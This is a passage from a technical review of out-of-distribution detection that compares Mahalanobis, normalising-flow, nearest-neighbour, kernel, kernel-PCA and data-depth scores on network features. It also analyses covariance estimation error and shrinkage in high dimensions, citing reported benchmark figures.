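If all classes have the same κ, the class whose central direction has the largest cosine with u has the highest density. Cosine similarity is therefore the spherical counterpart of the Mahalanobis score with the shared covariance replaced by a multiple of the identity. Dropping the covariance worsens detection, as the earlier comparison between cosine similarity and Mahalanobis++ on NINCO showed.

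Restricting a normal density to the sphere and rescaling it to integrate to 1 gives a Fisher–Bingham distribution, which keeps Σ as a parameter. Its log-density is −½(u − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − μ_c) minus a normalising constant. Mahalanobis++ can therefore be interpreted probabilistically, though only approximately, even though normalised features cannot be exactly normal. The interpretation is approximate because the normalising constant depends on μ_c, and so differs between classes, and because the sample mean and covariance are not the maximum-likelihood estimates for this distribution. Computing those estimates would require the normalising constant, which has no simple formula.

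### Normalising flows fitted to features

A normalising flow avoids choosing a simple family in advance. The change-of-variables formula turns its learned map T to a standard normal distribution into a density:

log p(x) = log N(T(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂T/∂x|

The second term accounts for how much T stretches or compresses the space around x. Using ‖T(x)‖ alone would give a distance like the transport distance, with the same risk of placing a sparse region at the centre.

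Ren and colleagues used a one-layer masked autoregressive flow, which transforms the features one at a time:

T_i(x) = (x_i − m_i) / s_i

A neural network computes m_i and s_i from the features before x_i. If every m_i is a linear function and every s_i is a constant, the distribution is normal and ‖T(x)‖² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The flow also allows curved relationships between features and spreads that vary with the preceding features. Gradient descent fits the network by maximising the density of the training features.

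With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, flows fitted to the classes reached an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 74.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Dividing by the density of a background flow raised this to 78.3%, still below the 81.0% that the relative score achieved with Gaussians. So the extra flexibility helped a little when the detector used the class density alone, but it made the likelihood ratio worse. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which may be too few for a flexible model to estimate the difference between two densities accurately. This was a single test with a one-layer flow, and a deeper flow or more data might reverse the result. The Gaussian version needs only averages and one matrix inversion per covariance, while a flow needs its own training run and choices of architecture that a developer cannot tune without OOD examples.

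## Nearest neighbours, kernels and data depth

A detector can also compare an input directly with stored training features, without assuming that the features follow a particular family of distributions. This matters most when a mean and covariance cannot describe the shape of the data.

Suppose twelve training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Their mean is the origin and their covariance is half the identity matrix, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point x is 2‖x‖². This is 2 at every training point and 0 at the origin, so the origin is scored as more typical than any of the training data, even though no training point lies near it.

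### Density from the distance to a neighbour

Let r_k(x) be the distance from x to the k-th nearest of n training points in d dimensions. A ball of this radius around x has volume V_d r_k^d, where V_d is the volume of the unit ball. If the density f barely changes inside the ball, the ball holds a share f(x) V_d r_k^d of the distribution. It also holds k of the n training points. Equating the two shares gives

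f(x) ≈ k / (n V_d r_k^d)

Only r_k depends on x, so inputs with a smaller r_k have a higher estimated density. On the ring with k = 2, r_k is 1 at the centre and 0.26 at a new point on the circle halfway between two adjacent training points, so the centre is now less familiar than the new point.

Taking logarithms connects this to the density-based distance:

−2 log f(x) ≈ constant + 2d log r_k(x)

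In 1,024 dimensions, a 1% increase in r_k adds about 20 to the squared distance. Small errors in r_k therefore change the estimated density enormously, but a detector needs only the ranking of the inputs.

Far from the training data, r_k is close to the distance from x to the whole data set. The estimated density there falls in proportion to r_k^(−d), much more slowly than a normal density would. It never reaches zero, so distant inputs don't tie. The ranking depends on the choice of coordinates, but whitening the features first removes this dependence.

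### The deep nearest-neighbour detector

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this idea to network features:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training input, divide it by its length and store it.
2. Normalise the features of a new input in the same way.
3. Find the distance r_k to the k-th nearest stored vector, whatever its class.
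4. Reject the input if r_k exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

Normalised vectors lie on a sphere, whose surface has one dimension fewer than the feature space, so the exponent in the density estimate is d − 1. This does not change the ranking. The cosine distance that Ray uses for a nearest-neighbour baseline also gives the same ranking, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2uᵀv for unit vectors.

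On an ImageNet network trained with a supervised contrastive objective, which pulls features of the same class together, omitting normalisation raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues explain that ID inputs had longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, so two ID feature vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet-1K, chosen by validation from ten values between 1 and 5,000. The last two are large relative to the classes, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ImageNet-1K about 1,300. On ImageNet-1K, the score is the radius of a neighbourhood containing nearly as many images as a whole class, so it can miss finer structure within a class.

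#### Memory and search time

A detector that stores every training vector needs a lot of memory. With 2,048 features in single precision, the vectors for the 1.28 million ImageNet images take about 10.5 gigabytes, while 1,000 class means and a shared covariance take about 25 megabytes.

Subsampling solves most of this problem. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The ratio k/n stays the same, so r_k still estimates the radius of a ball that contains the same share of the distribution, but with more noise. On the contrastive network, FPR95 rose from 38.5% to 39.2%.

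An exact search over the full set took 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the network itself, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence. With the 1% sample, the extra time was too small to show. The reported time for the Mahalanobis score was 35.8 milliseconds, probably because of how it was implemented. Multiplying by the inverse covariance separately for each class takes about 4 billion multiplications. Whitening the features once and comparing them with whitened class means takes about 6 million, far fewer than the 2.6 billion of an exact neighbour search. *ReMaD* (2026) still considers the nearest-neighbour method ill-suited to its goals, partly because comparing inputs with individual stored samples can require a lot of computation.

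#### The original results

The table shows the mean FPR95 (in per cent) over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| ID data and network | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, contrastive | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 54.7 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, contrastive | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B16 | 63.2 | 38.0 |

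Nearest neighbours did better on average in every row, but the results varied widely between test sets. On the first CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five sets, including house numbers (an FPR95 of 9.2% against 28.0%). Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two, with an FPR95 of 83.5% on photographs of places.

The comparison on networks without contrastive training also combines two changes, normalising the features and dropping the normal distribution. Its Mahalanobis baseline is the detector of Lee and colleagues, which doesn't normalise the features. Normalisation alone greatly improves the Mahalanobis score on many networks, so these rows cannot show how much of the gain comes from dropping the normal distribution.

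Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding r_k matches the optimal Bayes decision under estimated densities. They assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly wherever the estimated ID density falls below a cut-off, and they choose this cut-off to make the two rules agree, so the theorem adds little.

#### Diffuse classes

Like any single density for all classes, r_k leads the detector to reject mainly members of the most spread-out classes.

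The local outlier factor addresses this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, however, it had an FPR95 of 40.1%, against 11.1% for the plain neighbour distance. Contrastive training may have made the classes similarly compact, leaving little difference in density to correct. The local outlier factor may still help on networks whose classes differ more in density.

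### Later comparisons

In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) also found that nearest neighbours outperformed the original Mahalanobis detector. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 58.3% on near-OOD sets and 18.5% on far-OOD sets, compared with 87.7% and 44.6% for Mahalanobis. But the energy score, which needs no stored features, had a lower FPR95 of 50.6% on the near-OOD sets.

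The relative Mahalanobis score comes closer to nearest-neighbour performance than the plain score does. For a ResNet-18 on OpenOOD, *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) lists nearest-neighbour AUROCs of 90.6% (near) and 93.0% (far) on CIFAR-10, and 80.2% and 82.4% on CIFAR-100. In the experiments of Linderman and colleagues, the relative score came within a percentage point of all four figures. On these data, subtracting a background Gaussian improves on the plain score about as much as replacing the Gaussians with nearest neighbours.

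*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and identified groups statistically indistinguishable from the best. It left out the plain neighbour distance but included NNGuide, which combines similarity to neighbours with the energy score. On a convolutional network, NNGuide was often in the top group for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On fine-tuned vision transformers, no one family of scores was best on near-OOD images, and scores based on reconstruction error did best on more distant ones.

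In the same study, Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the top group on the smaller datasets. Across 47 ImageNet networks, however, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other, while the unnormalised Mahalanobis score was best in 6%. The test didn't include plain nearest neighbours, so it doesn't settle whether they are better than Mahalanobis++. It does show that a Gaussian score can compete with much more flexible ones once the features are normalised.

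### Kernel density estimates

The neighbour estimate fixes the number of points and lets the radius vary. A kernel density estimate does the opposite: it fixes a radius, or bandwidth, h, and adds up a small bump around every training point. With Gaussian bumps, the estimate is

f_h(x) = (1/n) Σ_i N(x; x_i, h²I)

This is a Gaussian mixture with one component per training point and a single free parameter. Replacing I with the data covariance makes the ranking independent of the choice of coordinates.

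The bandwidth determines what the score measures. When h is very small, the nearest training point dominates the sum, and −2h² log f_h(x) is approximately r₁(x)² plus a constant. The ranking is then that of the nearest neighbour. When h is very large, expanding the exponential gives

f_h(x) ≈ constant · [1 − (‖x − μ‖² + tr Σ) / (2h²)]

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the data. Ranking by density then means ranking by Euclidean distance from the mean, so the estimate loses all information about shape.

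For the ring, the estimated density at the centre is about 31 times lower than on the circle when the bandwidth h is 0.3, but 1.3 times higher when h is 1. Once h exceeds 1/√2 (about 0.71), the hole disappears and the centre becomes the densest point.

A developer can choose the bandwidth h without OOD examples by maximising the average log-density of held-out ID inputs. Very small bandwidths score badly because held-out points fall between the narrow kernels, and very large ones score badly because they spread probability over regions with no data.

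An experiment by Sun and colleagues may show how a poor bandwidth harms detection. They tested a one-class support vector machine, which accepts inputs where a weighted sum of kernels around training points is large, and obtained an FPR95 of 52.3% on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network. Their kernel was exp(−‖x − y‖²/512). Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so if the features were normalised, every kernel value lay between 0.992 and 1. A kernel this flat can hardly detect a hole or a gap, in which case the result is weak evidence against kernel methods in general.

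### A Mahalanobis distance after a nonlinear map

Another way to handle the ring is to add a feature that describes its shape and keep the Mahalanobis distance. Let

φ(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁² + x₂²)

The third coordinate is 1 for all twelve training points and 0 for the centre. The covariance in the new space is diag(½, ½, 0), which has no inverse because the third coordinate doesn't vary in the training data.

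Adding a small constant α to the diagonal fixes this. With α = 0.1, the squared distance from the new mean (0, 0, 1) is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 for every point on the circle and 1/0.1 = 10 at the centre, so the centre is now clearly unfamiliar. At twice the radius, the squared distance is 4/0.6 + 9/0.1 ≈ 97.

Nobody can design such a map by hand for network features. Kernel methods use a function k(x, y) that equals the inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(y) for some map φ, so a program can work with inner products without computing φ. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) corresponds to a map with infinitely many coordinates. Let λ_j be the variance of the mapped training data along the j-th eigenvector of their covariance, and a_j the coordinate of φ(x) − μ_φ along it, where μ_φ is the mean of the mapped data. The regularised squared distance is

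D_α²(x) = Σ_j a_j² / (λ_j + α) + b² / α

where b is the length of the part of φ(x) − μ_φ that lies outside every direction in which the training data vary. The sum has at most n − 1 terms, because n points vary in at most n − 1 directions. All the quantities can come from kernel values alone.

The formula shows why regularisation is necessary. As α approaches zero, the squared distance of every training point approaches n − 1, provided the points are distinct. Every other input has b > 0 under a Gaussian kernel, so its distance grows without bound. The detector then memorises the training set and rejects every new input, even one that closely resembles the training data.

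At the other extreme, a very large α gives all directions nearly equal weight. The ranking approaches that of

‖φ(x) − μ_φ‖² = k(x, x) − (2/n) Σ_i k(x, x_i) + constant

For a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1 and the sum is proportional to a kernel density estimate. With heavy regularisation, the ranking therefore approaches the density ranking, and useful values of α lie between the two extremes. A linear kernel with α = 0 gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance when the covariance is invertible. A Gaussian kernel generally gives a different distance even for normal data, so this version is not strictly a generalised Mahalanobis distance.

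### Kernel principal components

Principal component analysis avoids dividing by small variances. It keeps the q directions in which the training data vary most and measures how far an input lies from the subspace they span. If U_q holds those directions as columns, the reconstruction error is

e(x) = ‖(I − U_q U_qᵀ)(φ(x) − μ_φ)‖

The Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, while this error gives the first q directions no weight and all the others equal weight. The error is stable, but it cannot detect an input that is extreme only within the subspace spanned by the first q directions.

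Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this with a Gaussian kernel to features normalised to length 1. An earlier conference version with the same title (2024) obtained the normalisation and the kernel by analysing the nearest-neighbour detector. Normalisation removes differences in length, and the Gaussian kernel depends on the Euclidean distances that the detector compares.

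An exact calculation would need a table of kernel values between all pairs of training images, which for ImageNet-1K would take about 6.6 terabytes in single precision. Fang and colleagues replace the infinite map with a finite approximation. One version uses M random cosines:

φ_i(z) = √(2/M) cos(ω_iᵀz + u_i)

They draw ω_i from a normal distribution and u_i uniformly between 0 and 2π. The average of 2 cos(ωᵀx + u) cos(ωᵀy + u) over u is cos(ωᵀ(x − y)). Averaging this over normal ω with variance 2γ gives the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). Ordinary principal component analysis on the M new features therefore approximates kernel principal component analysis.

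The other version, the Nyström method, builds the new features from kernel values between an input and a small set of training images called landmarks. Fang and colleagues choose as landmarks the images on which the classifier's scores are least decisive, because they expect these images to lie near the boundary between ID and OOD inputs. Both versions store far less than the full training set if they use far fewer cosines or landmarks than there are training images.

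They also report that both approximations are close to an exact reconstruction error, but their formula for the exact error appears to be wrong. It multiplies the vector of kernel values between an input and the training points by the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. For an input far from all training points, those kernel values approach zero, so the formula gives an error near zero when it should be large. The detector doesn't use this formula.

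Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide independent support for the method. On fine-tuned vision transformers, kernel principal components were in the top group for moderately distant OOD images on three of the four ID datasets. On their convolutional network, other scores performed best, so the benefit seems to depend on the network.

### Data depth

Data depth ranks points by how central they are rather than by density. The half-space depth of a point, which John Tukey introduced in 1975, is the smallest share of the distribution in any half-space containing that point. In one dimension, it is one half at the median and falls towards zero in both tails.

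For normal data, depth and the Mahalanobis distance agree exactly. After whitening, the half-space through z with the least probability has its boundary perpendicular to z, so

depth(x) = Φ(−D(x))

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Defining the distance as −Φ⁻¹(depth(x)) therefore gives a generalised Mahalanobis distance. It is unchanged by any invertible linear change of coordinates, because such a change maps half-spaces to half-spaces.

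The ring shows the weakness of depth. The table uses the twelve training points and two test points, both in the direction halfway between two training points. A larger depth means that a point is more familiar. The last column averages over directions instead of taking the worst direction.

| Point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second neighbour | Half-space depth | Averaged depth |
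|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| On the circle | 2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.25 |
| At twice the radius | 8 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.11 |

Half-space depth and the Mahalanobis distance both rank the empty centre as the most familiar point possible. Only the neighbour distance ranks it as unusual. Half-space depth also cannot distinguish between the other two points, because both lie outside the polygon that the training points form. Computing depth separately for each class would still miss holes within a class.

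### Averaged depth in text classifiers

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, use the averaged version, known as integrated rank-weighted depth. Half-space depth requires a search for the worst direction, which is difficult in many dimensions. The averaged depth instead takes the mean over directions u of

min{F_u(uᵀx), 1 − F_u(uᵀx)}

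where F_u is the cumulative distribution of the training data projected onto u. In practice, a program samples random directions and counts how many training points fall on each side of x.

Averaging depth over random directions makes the calculation easy but loses linear invariance. In the example distribution, with standard deviations of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, the point (0, 2) is four standard deviations from the centre and (3, 0) is only one. Their averaged depths are about 0.24 and 0.19, however, so the method ranks (0, 2) as more typical. Most random directions include much of the large horizontal variation, which masks the unusual vertical position. Whitening would correct the order, but it requires estimating a covariance matrix, which the method was meant to avoid.

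Their detector, TRUSTED, averages an input's feature vectors over all the layers of a text classifier, computes the depth of this average among training inputs of the predicted class, and rejects the input if the depth is too low. Colombo and colleagues tested it on three pretrained language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) that they fine-tuned for sentiment, topic or question classification. The table's results are averages over 1,440 configurations. False alarms are ID inputs that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. This reverses the roles of ID and OOD inputs in FPR95 as used so far.

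| Score | Features | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | – | 89.7 | 45.5 |
| Mahalanobis | Last layer | 93.8 | 19.8 |
| Averaged depth | Last layer | 92.6 | 37.8 |
| Mahalanobis | Mean of all layers | 81.2 | 40.2 |
| Averaged depth (TRUSTED) | Mean of all layers | 97.0 | 15.4 |

When only the last layer was used, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with data depth made detection worse and nearly doubled the false alarms. TRUSTED's advantage comes from combining depth with averaging across layers, because averaging improved detection with depth but made it much worse with the Mahalanobis distance.

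Colombo and colleagues suggest that features averaged across layers violate the normality assumption more strongly. These figures are also consistent with another explanation, that the averaged features vary very little in some directions. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations in such directions, while depth mostly ignores them. The benefit also varied with the task. On movie-review sentences, TRUSTED's AUROC was 93.8%, against 86.3% for the Mahalanobis score, but on question classification the Mahalanobis score led by 99.0% to 97.6%.

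### Combining neighbours with a Mahalanobis distance

Neighbour and Mahalanobis scores make different errors, so adding them may help. In COMBOOD, Rajasekaran and colleagues compute

score = −√d log r_k − ½ (y − μ)ᵀ(M + C·I)⁻¹(y − μ) + constant

where a larger score means more familiar. The first term uses the distance r_k among normalised features from the layer before the class scores, and d is the number of those features. The second term uses a different vector y, which contains the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer of the network. A power transform makes the distribution of each of these values more symmetric, and the method then standardises them. M is their covariance and μ their mean over all training images, with no class labels.

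The constant C regularises the covariance. With C = 0 the second term uses the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and with a very large C it ranks inputs by Euclidean distance. Rajasekaran and colleagues recommend C = 1 after comparing test-set AUROC for different values, so the choice is not independent of the reported results.

If the two sets of features were independent, adding their log-densities would give the log of their joint density. The neighbour estimate of the first log-density is −d log r_k plus a constant, but COMBOOD uses √d in place of d. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features, this reduces the multiplier from 512 to about 23, the value that would apply if the data locally filled only about 23 dimensions. COMBOOD's stated reason for avoiding weights is that a user would have to choose them arbitrarily, but √d is effectively a weight.

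The table shows AUROC in per cent for each part and for their sum. The ImageNet groups follow the first version of OpenOOD, which counted the iNaturalist plants as near-OOD.

| ID data and OOD group | Regularised Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
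| ImageNet-1K, near | 62.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 88.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

Most of COMBOOD's performance on near-OOD images comes from the neighbour part. Adding the Mahalanobis part gains about half a point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but loses 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. Rajasekaran and colleagues write that COMBOOD beats ODIN, a softmax detector that perturbs its inputs, in all experiments, but on CIFAR-100 COMBOOD scores 78.8% and ODIN 79.8%.

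The Mahalanobis part is more useful on far-OOD images, but its benefit varies widely between datasets. For the CIFAR-100 network, it reached 98.8% on house numbers, against 84.2% for nearest neighbours, but only 60.4% on handwritten digits, against 82.4%. The sum of the two scored 97.7% on house numbers, which kept nearly all of the gain, and 77.7% on digits, several points below nearest neighbours alone.

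These results don't show that the Mahalanobis distance itself supplies the missing information, because the two parts use different features. The extreme values come from every activation layer and keep the magnitude information that normalisation removes. A nearest-neighbour score on the same extreme values might add just as much.

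## Estimating distances and densities in high dimensions

A developer has to estimate the mean, covariance and density of the features from a finite training set. The estimation error hardly matters with two features and a thousand examples, but with 1,024 features it can determine whether a detector works.

### Error in the covariance matrix

Suppose that a class has normal features whose true covariance is the identity matrix, so the variance is 1 in every direction. A developer estimates the covariance from n examples in d dimensions. The eigenvalues of the estimate are the variances along its own principal directions, and they should all be 1. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, when n and d are both large they instead spread over the interval from

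(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

*Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (Gavish, Talmon and colleagues, 2019) uses this form of the law. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) gives a version for other true covariances.

An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. With 1,024 features, the interval runs from about 0.013 to 3.56. In the worst direction, the estimated variance is about 79 times too small, so the Mahalanobis distance weights deviations in that direction about 79 times too heavily.

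With 1,300 examples, the estimated variance of any combination of features chosen in advance has a typical error of √(2/1,300), or about 4%. But there are so many ways to combine 1,024 features that some combinations, by chance, barely vary in the sample. Inverting the covariance matrix gives those combinations the most weight.

If S is the estimated covariance and the mean is known, the expected squared distance of a new point from the same class is

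E[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)] = d · n / (n − d − 1)

In 1,024 dimensions, when the covariance is estimated from 1,300 training examples, new points from the same normal distribution have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4,840, instead of the 1,024 expected with the true covariance. The training points average exactly 1,024 because the estimate is computed from them. These averages are the same for normal data with any invertible covariance, because invertible linear transformations don't change the distance.

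Setting the threshold on held-out inputs corrects for the inflation but not for the added noise. Suppose an OOD input lies r standard deviations from where it would be if it were ID. This shift adds about r²/(1 − d/n) to its squared distance, while the standard deviation of the squared distances of ID inputs grows from √(2d) to about √(2d)/(1 − d/n)^(3/2). If we measure the separation between ID and OOD inputs as the ratio of the shift to this standard deviation, estimation error multiplies it by roughly √(1 − d/n).

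| Examples, for 1,024 features | Range of eigenvalues | Mean squared distance of a new ID point | Separation retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 0.013 to 3.56 | 4,840 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 0.30 to 2.11 | 1,288 | 89% |
| 10,240 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1,138 | 95% |
| 1,280,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1,025 | over 99.9% |

Ten examples per feature are therefore enough to keep most of the separation, but an ImageNet class has barely more than one.

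### Shared or separate covariances

Pooling all 1.28 million ImageNet images almost eliminates the sampling error in a shared covariance, but more data will not correct the error that arises when classes have different covariances. In SwinV2-B, class variances typically differ from the shared variance by about half. Estimating the variance from a single class gives an error of only about 4% in any direction chosen in advance. The class covariance can still give a worse distance, because inverting it magnifies the errors in the directions where it is least accurate. This is consistent with the poor ImageNet results that Linderman and colleagues obtained with full class covariances, even with a prior that pulled them towards the shared one.

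In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) argue that estimation error makes the Mahalanobis distance ineffective for near-OOD inputs. They simulated 2,000 independent standard normal features and OOD inputs whose mean was shifted by 8. They concluded that the distance did not separate the two groups when it was estimated from 5,000 training points. With 50,000 points, their measure of separation rose from 39 to 154.

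That measure exaggerates the effect of the training set. It divides the difference between the mean distances by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of test points grows, and there were as many test points as training points. Dividing the measure by the square root of the number of test points gives 0.55 and 0.69. For roughly normal scores, these correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%, while the exact covariance would give about 76%. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the random variation of 2,000 features, which would remain even if the covariance were known.

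In a simulation with two clusters of 1,000 points each, the AUROC of the shared-covariance distance fell to about 50% in 2,000 dimensions, while that of the local outlier factor stayed well above chance. After subtracting two cluster means, 2,000 points can vary in at most 1,998 directions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The comparison also favours the local outlier factor because that method uses Euclidean distances, which are exactly right when the true covariance is the identity.

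Maciejewski and colleagues then tested a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features, trained on CIFAR-10, and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features, trained on CIFAR-100. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 93.0 | 87.4 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| Diagonal class covariances | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 69.8 |
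| Shared covariance | 91.1 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| Full class covariances | 89.3 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Local outlier factor | 93.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 73.4 |

They conclude that no version is best everywhere, which the table supports, although it covers only one network per dataset. The near-OOD results are harder to reconcile with their emphasis on estimation error. The shared covariance has far less sampling error than the full class covariances, yet it had the lowest AUROC of all five distances in both near-OOD tests. On CIFAR-10, full class covariances beat it by almost eight points. A shared shape that does not fit the classes, or low-variance directions that carry no useful information, could explain this better. (The class covariances for CIFAR-100 need more caution. With 500 images and 1,664 features they have no inverse, and the study does not explain how it computed the distance.)

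They also measured the gap between training and test images of the same class. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 classes, their statistic was 40 for full class covariances and about 9 for both the shared covariance and the Euclidean distance. Covariance error cannot affect a Euclidean distance, so the gap of 9 probably arises because the network clusters its training images more tightly than new ones.

### Pseudo-inverses and shrinkage

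When there are fewer examples than features, the estimated covariance has some eigenvalues of zero, so it has no inverse. A common substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. The resulting distance ignores every direction in which the training data did not vary, however far a new input deviates along it. For the ring of twelve training points with the squared radius as a third feature, the pseudo-inverse would discard that third feature, the only one that reveals the empty centre.

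Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance Σ̂ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α λ̄ I

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue of Σ̂ and α lies between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αλ̄. With α = 0.1, the range from 0.013 to 3.56 becomes 0.11 to 3.31, so the largest eigenvalue is about 30 times the smallest instead of 280 times. Adding a constant C to the diagonal of the covariance, as *XOOD* (2022) does, gives the same ranking of inputs when C = αλ̄/(1 − α).

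Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested these repairs on requests to digital assistants. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five examples per class. On a dataset called ROSTD, this gave them 60 examples for estimating the covariance and an AUROC of 85.0%. When they kept the same network but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9%. The network's features therefore already separated the inputs, and the lower AUROC came from the poor covariance estimate. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, which are too few to make a 768-dimensional covariance invertible, so invertibility alone cannot explain the improvement.

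The table compares estimators when only the small training set is available. The fixed shrinkage estimator uses α = 0.1, and the diagonal estimator ignores all correlations. All figures except the number of examples are AUROC in per cent.

| Dataset | Training examples | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
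| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150, five per class | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| CLINC150, ten per class | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

On ROSTD, shrinkage recovers about two thirds of the detection performance lost to the small sample. The diagonal version does nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from including hundreds of directions that were previously ignored, and little comes from better estimates of the correlations. The benefit disappears by 1,500 examples. Even in the smallest samples, shrinkage beats the energy score, which needs no covariance estimate, by at most 1.5 points.

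#### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula for calculating α from the training data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance entries. In Talur and colleagues' tests, it performed almost exactly like α = 0.1. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies the formula to a shared covariance of features from detected objects.

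Ledoit and Wolf (2012) explain in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the large eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix tend to be too large and the small ones too small. Moving all of them towards their average helps most when d/n is large or the true eigenvalues are close together. It hardly improves the covariance estimate when there are many examples per feature and the eigenvalues are widely spread.

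Shrinking the shared covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity can change the Mahalanobis distance even when the original estimate is accurate. Suppose that the eigenvalues of 1,000 features are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1/150. With a shrinkage weight of α = 0.1, the largest eigenvalue falls by about 8%, but the smallest almost quadruples, so deviations in that direction contribute only about a quarter as much to the squared distance. This changes which inputs the detector flags as out-of-distribution, even though there was no estimation error to correct.

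More flexible methods correct each eigenvalue separately. But these shrinkage estimators keep the eigenvectors of the sample covariance, as *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (2024) points out, and those eigenvectors are also inaccurate.

Gavish and colleagues show by how much. In their model, a few directions carry a signal with extra variance ℓ, on top of noise with variance 1 in every direction. If ℓ is greater than √(d/n), the squared cosine of the angle between the true and the estimated signal direction approaches

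(ℓ² − β) / (ℓ² + βℓ), where β = d/n

With 1,024 features and 1,300 examples, a direction with ℓ = 2 has three times the variance of the noise, but the estimated direction is about 41 degrees off. Below ℓ ≈ 0.89, the estimated direction is unrelated to the true one, and correcting the eigenvalues cannot recover the signal. With 1.28 million examples, the error for ℓ = 2 falls to about 1.4 degrees.

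#### Discarding directions

Their optimal correction gives zero weight to every direction that looks like noise. *ReMaD* applies a simpler version to OOD detection. It keeps the directions with the largest within-class variance until they account for 99% of the total, and discards the rest. If the eigenvalue at the 95% mark still exceeds 1% of the largest eigenvalue, it uses 95% as the cutoff.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested their method on features from three CLIP-style networks without fine-tuning. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, it raised AUROC over the unmodified Mahalanobis distance by an average of 2.3 points on near-OOD images and 6.0 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of tumour images, the gains were about one point or less. These networks have 512 to 768 features, so ImageNet has more than enough images to estimate the covariance. The gain there must come mainly from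 ignoring unhelpful directions rather than from avoiding badly estimated variances.

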